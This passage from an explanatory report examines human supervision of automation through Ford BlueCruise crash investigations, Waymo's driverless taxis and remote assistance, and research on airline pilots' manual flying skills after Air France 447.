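- It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to allow less speeding.
- It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial driving automation.
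- It asked NHTSA to require these cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash, and to notify the manufacturer when one happens. (These were two separate recommendations.)
- It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing such systems, including how to keep drivers engaged and how fast the systems should be allowed to go.

Ford replied, in a statement carried by ArcaMax, that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". It called alcohol impairment a key factor in the crashes and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The first point is correct but not very reassuring, because Ford had designed the cruise control not to brake for a stationary car at that speed. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to count failures of this kind, in which nothing breaks but the machine encounters a situation it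 cannot handle.

Shepardson reported that Ford noted the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes. In the other, in San Antonio, the impaired driver was in the stopped Honda. His drinking may explain why the Honda was stopped in the lane, but not why the Mach-E driver, who was sober and had 12 seconds to see it, drove into it.

NHTSA had opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after learning of the two crashes, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage.

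### Partial driving automation in everyday use

Two crashes can show how supervision fails but not how often, which researchers have studied by following drivers on ordinary roads. Several of the studies the NTSB reviewed found that drivers handle phones and touchscreens more, and look away from the road for longer at a time, when partial driving automation is on. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared generations of one carmaker's system and found that drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with the later versions, which could steer for longer without interruption. Endsley's automation conundrum predicts this pattern, and the evidence here comes from people driving as they normally would on real roads rather than from students in a simulator.

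Those studies measure attention, which matters only if it affects crashes. Cicchino (2024), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial driving automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, she found that the added automation did not reduce crash rates, and concluded that it is a convenience rather than a safety feature. Her result also does not show that partial driving automation makes crashes more common. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed, so the finding may not apply to newer hands-free systems.

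Ford announced in December 2026 that drivers had covered a billion miles hands-free, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Between July 2021 and December 2025, the company reported 35 crashes involving partial driving automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal. Dividing the crashes by the miles would mean very little, because the periods differ, the crash reports also cover hands-on use, and hands-free driving takes place only on divided highways, which are safer than most roads. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of similar cars driven by hand on the same highways.

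The crash count is probably too low as well, because a carmaker may well never hear of many less serious crashes. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when an employee saw the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the fatal Philadelphia crash after a month, from the investigators.

### Watching the driver or giving the driver some steering

One way to improve this arrangement is to keep the driver passive but monitor attention more strictly. The NTSB pointed out that the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, already rewards stricter monitors than Ford's.

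| | Monitor in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated looks away |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

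A monitor that met these criteria should have detected the distraction in both crashes. It would have warned the San Antonio driver at least two seconds earlier each time he looked away for long, and it would not have rated him attentive at the end. Earlier warnings might not have changed his behavior, since he had already received two in half a minute and went back to the screen after both. A stricter count would probably help most if it triggered something stronger than another chime, such as slowing the car or ending hands-free driving for the rest of the trip.

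A camera also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Even drivers who see a hazard may not act. The NTSB cites an experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which drivers detected a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it. Better monitoring addresses the first part of the action loop, perceiving the situation, but not the driver's choice of action.

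The other remedy is to give the driver part of the steering, as in haptic shared control. Steering has an advantage over most of the manual tasks in the laboratory experiments because the driver has to look along the lane, where a stopped car would appear. In the flight simulation, by contrast, tracking drew people's eyes away from the engine gauges. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whom NTSB also cites, found that drivers stayed more engaged when a light touch was enough to override the automation. Drivers could feel that the car held its lane less precisely, which seems to have discouraged them from leaving everything to the automation.

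BlueCruise already let drivers steer within the lane, but this did not keep the San Antonio and Philadelphia drivers steering, because they had no need to. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it while holding a phone.

Requiring hands on the wheel also differs from shared control, because it only checks that the driver's hands are there, while shared control has the driver do some of the steering. In 2016, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, while using the company's Autopilot system, which checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and had sensed the driver's hands for 25 seconds. Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel and found that the car had to remind them about once every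 3.2 miles.

The benefit that Fuchs and colleagues describe is available only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so a carmaker cannot offer it with hands-free driving. This may be why NTSB's recommendations don't go as far as its argument. NTSB wrote that designing cars to keep drivers engaged is a stronger approach than telling them to pay attention, but it asked Ford only for better monitoring, emergency braking that stays on and tighter speed settings. It asked for engagement by design only in the guidelines it wants from the Department of Transportation.

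For a sober driver on a long trip, a real share of the steering seems a better remedy than strict camera monitoring, because it gives the driver a reason to look up before any warning is due. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody has compared crash rates under the two approaches. Shared steering would also have done little for the driver in Philadelphia. Someone with twice the legal level of alcohol should neither share control of a car nor supervise one, and the useful safeguard there would have been a car that detected her intoxication and prevented her from driving.

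Better braking might save more lives than either remedy. A US standard will require emergency braking to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph. NTSB calculated that a car going 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The slower impact would cut the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%. Such braking would help whether or not the driver was paying attention. But most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, and the standard does not specify how much a car going faster than 62 mph must slow down.

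### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has required new car models since 2024 to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, during both manual driving and partial driving automation. It extended the requirement to all new cars in July 2026. Euro NCAP's criteria are stricter but voluntary, and a carmaker that ignores them risks a lower rating. Since 2024 Euro NCAP has also tested how adaptive cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, and its current tests go up to about 80 mph. The Mach-E's cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

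UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets separate approval requirements for driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed together. It applies in countries that have adopted the UN's vehicle approval system, which the United States has not.

When NTSB published its findings in March 2026, the United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for partial driving automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rate these systems, but they sometimes rate the same cars differently, and both had rated BlueCruise well compared with its competitors. Congress had ordered NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. The agency missed that deadline and had not said when it would propose the rule.

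The European Union and the United States also have different rules on what cars must record about a crash. Cars in the European Union must record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before impact. American cars must record basic data such as speed and braking, but not whether the automation was on. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring such data. In the San Antonio crash, the module meant to record what the car's sensors detected saved nothing, possibly because it lost power, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda.

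Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that Ford plans to introduce a second generation of BlueCruise in 2027, on a pickup truck that will start at about $30,000. The system will handle more of the trip, driving from the highway entrance to the exit, including interchanges, but the driver will still have to supervise.

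## Driverless taxis: taking the driver out

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the controls. Its record is the strongest evidence against keeping a person in the action loop, because it covers hundreds of millions of miles on public roads.

A computer cannot drink or look down at a touchscreen, which supports De Winter's argument for delegating the driving. Removing the driver also changes the engineering problem. Ford could rely on the driver, who remained responsible, to respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling at high speed. A company with no driver in the car has to handle every such case another way. Because no overseer will catch the machine's failures, the company has to make them rare and, as far as possible, harmless.

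### What the car does and what remote staff do

Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on SAE's scale. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only in certain areas or conditions. Nobody has to take over, because the car should manage its own failures and come to a safe stop.

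When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is empty or clean. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane, or propose a path (Waymo, 2024). The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect, and can delay or reject it.

Agents cannot steer or brake, and they do not watch cars in case something goes wrong. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Signals between a car and an agent take roughly 0.15 to 0.25 seconds each way. That delay would matter a great deal if agents steered remotely, but it matters little here because the car does its own braking and swerving.

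Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that year how often their remote staff help, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to say. The frequency matters because a car that needed advice at every junction would be poor evidence for removing people. Waymo's staffing does limit how much help its cars can get. Seventy agents for 3,000 cars gives each car, on average, 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour, or somewhat more if part of the fleet is parked. People can't be doing much of the driving at that rate, although a few seconds of advice could still prevent a crash.

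The companies' replies also describe what happens if nobody answers. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe without a reply, for instance by pulling off the freeway. In the same set of letters, Waymo wrote that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

Markey's office objected that this assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. Where the car stops also matters, as the Honda in the centre lane in San Antonio showed. If a Waymo car is stuck in the lane next to the shoulder, an agent can use a tool to prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph. Waymo said in February that staff had used the tool only in training, but its existence suggests that the company does not expect every car to stop somewhere safe.

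### The record through June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have been in about 58, a reduction of 95%.

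Waymo's own staff did the analysis. They used crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, applied methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals, and put the data online for others to check.

The human benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The analysts gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since two human drivers who hit each other add two vehicles to the benchmark.

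The most debatable step is a correction for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the analysts raised the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The result does not depend on the correction, because it was not used for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the latter fell by 82%.

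The benefit varies much more by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With motorcycles | 43 | 8 | −82% |

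Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, and a car has less control over what hits it from behind than over what it hits. This probably explains part of the smaller reduction, and cars stopping unexpectedly could explain some of it too.

The size of the reduction also depends on the local drivers. It was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmark was much higher in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates in the two cities were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86.

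The data cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 271 million miles would result in between three and four deaths on average, and there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing no more than one. The calculation is rough because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads, but it shows why Waymo does not report deaths separately.

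The benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for asking whether these taxis make the streets safer, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate that because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Comparing the taxis with newer cars is easier. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

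No one compared the taxis with the same cars under shared control, either. The record shows that a very good machine without a driver does better than the average driver on city streets. It doesn't show whether an alert person with a hand on the wheel would improve the machine's driving further or make it worse, as drivers in the simulator did when they fought correct swerves.

### Mistakes that the car does not ask about

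Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways, which the benchmark leaves out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Seven more followed in the San Francisco area in May, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The software had either missed the signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix.

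The same problem recurred after the cars returned to freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

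Two more recalls followed that month, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

An attentive driver would probably have noticed the closures. A remote agent could have recognised them too, but only if the car had requested help, and a missed sign does not trigger a request. Remote assistance helps when the software detects its own uncertainty. If the software makes a mistake without detecting any, a person in the car might catch it, but a person in an operations centre will not learn of it in time.

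These incidents also show that the cars' errors come in groups. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes on different days, the cars all run much the same software, so five drove into closed roads in one city in a single day. Shared software also lets Waymo correct or restrict every car at once. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing would continue with trained specialists, presumably behind the wheel, which would put people back in the part of the task where the cars had proved unreliable.

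### When the person gives the wrong answer

Even when the car sends its question to a person, that person can cause a failure by answering wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus.

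The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not established why the agent got it wrong. Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, but that seems unlikely because the bus was standing still with its lights flashing. More importantly, the office was right that the car's ability to reject bad advice did not help. The software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting the agent's answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

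The agent's job resembled the approval roles that Bainbridge distrusted. The agent had to judge one detail of a scene moments after working on another car's problem, without having driven up to the scene or taking any part in what followed. Keeping a person in the loop this way introduced a human error without providing the benefits of a human driver.

People at the scene sometimes have to do more than answer. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to do a small part of the absent driver's job by moving a Waymo car at a shooting in Austin. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in and almost a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation, and then drove the car into a parking garage. This took less than three minutes in all, which is quick for someone unfamiliar with the car but a long time for an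 officer at a shooting.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars wait at the junction until the agent answers.

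This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking its cars or returning them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it in the other cases. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency responders had moved by hand.

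If *c* agents each need *s* minutes per request, together they can handle *c* / *s* requests a minute. A queue builds up whenever requests arrive faster than that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 agents serve 800 cars and take half a minute per request, so they can handle 60 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute, well within the agents' capacity. If the traffic lights go out and each car asks once every eight minutes of driving, the agents get 100 requests a minute and the queue grows.

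The queue stops growing only because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when 480 cars are still driving, since they send exactly the 60 requests a minute that the agents can handle. The other 320 cars are standing still, each for more than five minutes. If cars sent requests half as often, the agents would get 50 a minute and the queue would almost disappear.

A small staff can support many cars because the cars usually need help at different times. A power cut, a flood or a large public event can make many of them need it at once. A staff sized for the average day would then be too small, but hiring for the worst day would mean paying many people to sit idle most of the time, and idle supervisors have trouble staying alert.

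Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals surge. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when the staff are overloaded. This is a sensible limit if the company acts before a queue forms.

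During the power cut, the cars could handle most dark junctions, but waiting for human confirmation held some of them up. This suggests that a human check doesn't always add safety. However, Waymo had added the check out of caution, and the filing doesn't show how many cars would have made a dangerous crossing without it.

### Conditions for removing the driver

Taking the driver out is easiest to defend within a limited operating area, because engineers can then keep the car away from conditions it handles badly. In spring 2026, Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane and then drive into it. The company had no permanent fix yet, but it updated its maps and tightened the limits on driving in bad weather (NHTSA, 2026).

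The car must also be able to reach a safe stop without help. The power cut shows that this condition applies to the fleet as well as to each car. Dozens of taxis waiting at a junction can block an ambulance, even if waiting would be a sensible precaution for one taxi. A stop should count as safe only if it leaves the road usable and does not depend on a person answering quickly.

Reliability has to be measured in the conditions where the car will drive. Waymo has such measurements for injuries on surface streets in five cities, but it had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the 82% figure was no reason to expect its cars to handle a closed ramp.

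Finally, a company has to take responsibility for the driving. Waymo's help pages have said that the car is responsible for its own driving. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car is not a legal person and cannot be responsible for anything. The company is in a good position to take that responsibility because it owns the whole fleet and can update or ground it. Ford, by contrast, first heard of the San Antonio crash from an internet forum.

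But a responsible company still needs someone to check its repairs. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they could drive on before a school bus had finished loading, and said they all already had the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

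## Airline pilots and the practice of flying by hand

Airlines automated most of the work of flying decades before Waymo ran its first taxi, but they kept two pilots in the cockpit. Thanks to the selection and training that Abbink described, these pilots are probably the best-prepared supervisors of automation, but they fly by hand for only a small part of most flights. If people need hands-on practice to keep their ability to catch failures, airline pilots should show signs of losing it.

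### Four systems that pilots combine

Jamieson and Skraaning's point about pilots combining automated functions is easier to see from what each system does.

| System | What it does | What it leaves to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computer | Stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts the next leg at each waypoint | Entering the route and checking progress |
| Flight director | Works out the pitch and roll needed and shows them as crossbars on the main display | Moving the controls to match the crossbars |
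| Autopilot | Moves the controls | Deciding what it should follow |
| Autothrottle | Adjusts engine power to hold a speed | Checking the speed, and sometimes choosing it |

Pilots mix these systems because the part of the work they want to do themselves changes during a flight. Shortly after 2:08 a.m. on 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 turned 12 degrees left over the Atlantic, probably to avoid bad weather. They selected a new heading, which overrode the programmed route while the autopilot kept flying the aircraft. A pilot who wants practice might instead switch off the autopilot and steer by the flight director's crossbars.

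A pilot can choose an action and have the machine carry it out, or carry out an action the machine has chosen. These two arrangements exercise different skills, and no single scale of automation can rank one above the other.

Mixing also gives pilots more to keep track of. *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, by NASA researcher Barshi (2024), gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which the Soviet Union shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The pilots probably did not realise that their Boeing 747 was still holding a heading and had never switched to following its programmed route.

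### Air France 447

Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit at 35,000 feet. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the next four and a half minutes from the flight recorders.

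Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The control law also changed, which is the set of rules by which the computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. With the change from normal law to alternate law, the computers no longer prevented the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

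A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift. The cure is to lower the nose. But the pilot flying made large movements from side to side to keep the wings level, and he also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which it could do only by giving up speed. If thrust exactly cancels drag, an aircraft that starts at speed v₀ and climbs a height h is left with

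v = √(v₀² − 2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) from roughly 240 metres a second, v is about 199, a loss of 17%. The displayed airspeed fell further, from 275 knots to 185, because of the thinner air and because the engines were not making up for the drag.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, and the co-pilot on the right takes the controls |
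| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

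The co-pilot who was not flying noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The pilot flying held the stick throughout, but he could feel little through it of the approaching stall. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while the speed drops has to keep pulling harder, and can feel that something is wrong. In this alternate law, the A330 needed no such pull. BEA thought the missing sensation could have contributed to his failure to recognise the stall.

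Other feedback was misleading. The flight director's crossbars disappeared when the airspeed readings became unreliable and then came back, at one point indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thought it likely that the pilot tried to follow them. If so, he was following incorrect computer guidance while flying by hand.

The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid, which stopped the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it. People learn from their actions only if they get accurate feedback, and here the right action appeared to cause the alarm.

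### What the investigators found

BEA's findings on the accident suggest that the co-pilots had never acquired the particular skill they needed. This explanation fits the findings better than the common claim that the accident proves automation had worn away the pilots' flying skills. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year or so, but not at high altitude. They had learned about stalls in basic training and in a session or two for an earlier type of Airbus, at about 10,000 feet, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is wider. During that training, they also knew to expect the stall warning.

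BEA's investigators emphasized surprise, confused teamwork and a cockpit that made the fault hard to identify. The crew received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed data. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have made that warning harder to take in. The pilot may have mistaken the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. Crews in earlier incidents where the airspeed readings failed had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, so BEA thought another crew might well react the same way.

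The "lost skills" reading still has some support. BEA wrote that current training limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic airmanship, and an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots flew poorly. BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying, including stall recovery at high altitude. But the pilot flying had held a glider licence since 2001, so he had once flown without any automation. One accident cannot show how well he would have handled the same failure when he was flying gliders, so researchers have to test many pilots to find out whether skills fade.

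### Hand-eye skills and thinking skills

Military researchers have studied forgetting for decades because, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out, soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. In the classic experiment on flying, Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) tested people trained to fly on instruments after four months without practice. They were still good at scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Other laboratory work also found that tracking skills last better than memory for procedures.

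Airline pilots fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. They flew with full automation, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand without it, which pilots call flying on raw data.

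The pilots mostly flew well by hand. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with full automation, 23% of the time by hand with the flight director, and 15% of the time by hand on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had the clearest trouble with missed approaches, a busy manoeuvre in which they broke off a landing and climbed away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

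The pilots did much worse when they had to do the mental work the automation normally did. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned but no longer practised. They could tune the beacons and fly to them, but seven of the 16 misjudged when to break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

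Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter lagged, all the pilots said something was wrong, yet 12 of the 16 followed it and left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, as they had on flight 447, 15 of the 16 triggered a stall warning. Fourteen responded correctly at first by lowering the nose, but half of them set off the warning four or more times before resolving the problem.

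This suggests that pilots keep the skill of carrying out an action longer than the skill of deciding what to do. That complicates the argument that people should keep their hands on the controls, because a pilot who flies by hand but follows the flight director lets the computer decide what to do, and so doesn't practise the skill that fades sooner. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but only two said they did so with it off.

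Hand-flying also seemed to help pilots keep their attention on the flight, especially when they did more of the task themselves. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% when flying by hand on raw data.

Other researchers have found more decline in hand-eye skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets flew a raw-data approach by hand. The long-haul pilots, who made two or three landings a month compared with 16 or 17 for the short-haul pilots, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. *A flight simulator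 study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, also found that practice and training affected performance among 57 Airbus pilots.

Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) linked pilots' hand-flying performance to how much they had recently flown by hand, rather than to their longer-term experience. The link was noticeable in how well they held their airspeed, which matters because poor speed control has contributed to many accidents involving manual flying.

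These results conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged how far each pilot strayed from the ideal approach, which also picks up small losses of precision that a pilot can have and still land safely.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

None of these studies tested the same pilots before and after they came to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well their 16 pilots could once navigate by radio beacon, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. They also could not determine from their percentages exactly how much faster thinking skills fade than hand-eye skills, because misreading a chart and missing a speed by 10 knots are errors on tasks of different difficulty.

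Haslbeck and Hoermann had a comparison group, but airlines and pilots' own careers had determined who flew long-haul. The two fleets may have differed in aircraft, fatigue, training or the kind of pilot they attracted. Choosing pilots at random from each fleet avoids testing only keen volunteers, but it does not remove any such differences between the fleets.

The study found that long-haul pilots fly less accurately, which is good evidence that practice matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of automation, the cause given in the paper's subtitle. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too. Long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are long, and they would land just as rarely without autopilots.

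Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56. They interpret this to mean that some pilots let their thoughts drift whenever the computer navigates, and so lose the skill of following a flight. But a pilot who is easily distracted, or was tired that day, would also score badly on both measures. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8.

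A better test would randomly assign some pilots to fly more by hand for a year and compare everyone's skills before and after. Studies of deskilling among doctors face a similar difficulty. Until someone runs such a trial with airline pilots, regulators have to act on plausible but incomplete evidence.

### Practice on the line and in the simulator

In 2017 the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to keep pilots proficient at hand-flying, both in training and on ordinary flights. Its 2022 guidance on flight path management treats hand-flying as part of the wider job of controlling an aircraft's path and energy, with or without automation. Both documents are advisory, so airlines still largely decide when their pilots may switch the automation off. Casner and colleagues wrote in 2014 that many airlines allowed it occasionally. Some have also added simulator sessions, according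 to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit.

Hand-flying with passengers on board creates some risk now in return for less risk later. It is worth it if

s × d < p × g

where s is the share of flights on which pilots practise, d is the added chance of an accident on such a flight, p is the chance that any given flight will require a difficult takeover, and g is how much practice reduces the chance of an accident during that takeover.

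Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots practise flying by hand on one flight in ten, that one flight in 100,000 requires a difficult takeover, and that practice cuts the chance of an accident during such a takeover from 2% to 1%. Practice then reduces accidents overall only if it adds less than a one-in-a-million chance of an accident to each flight on which pilots do it. A simulator study of a few dozen pilots could not detect a difference that small.

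Airlines can keep the added risk low by limiting practice to good weather and quiet airspace. In the simulator, pilots who drifted off the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing, which suggests that most such errors are recoverable. But easy conditions also make the practice less like an emergency. Such practice probably cannot prepare pilots for flight 447's problem, since nobody should practise stalling an airliner with passengers aboard.

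A simulator can reproduce the stall, the altitude and the false readings without endangering anyone, but pilots usually know what is coming. The BEA observed that simulator exercises follow set scenarios and leave out the shock of a real failure. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspected that this training covered only a few familiar failures.

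It makes sense for pilots to practice often on ordinary flights and to use the simulator for rare and dangerous situations, where failures should vary and come without warning. On ordinary flights, pilots should sometimes turn off the flight director as well as the autopilot. Casner and colleagues thought that following the flight director's crossbars probably does too little to keep instrument scanning sharp.

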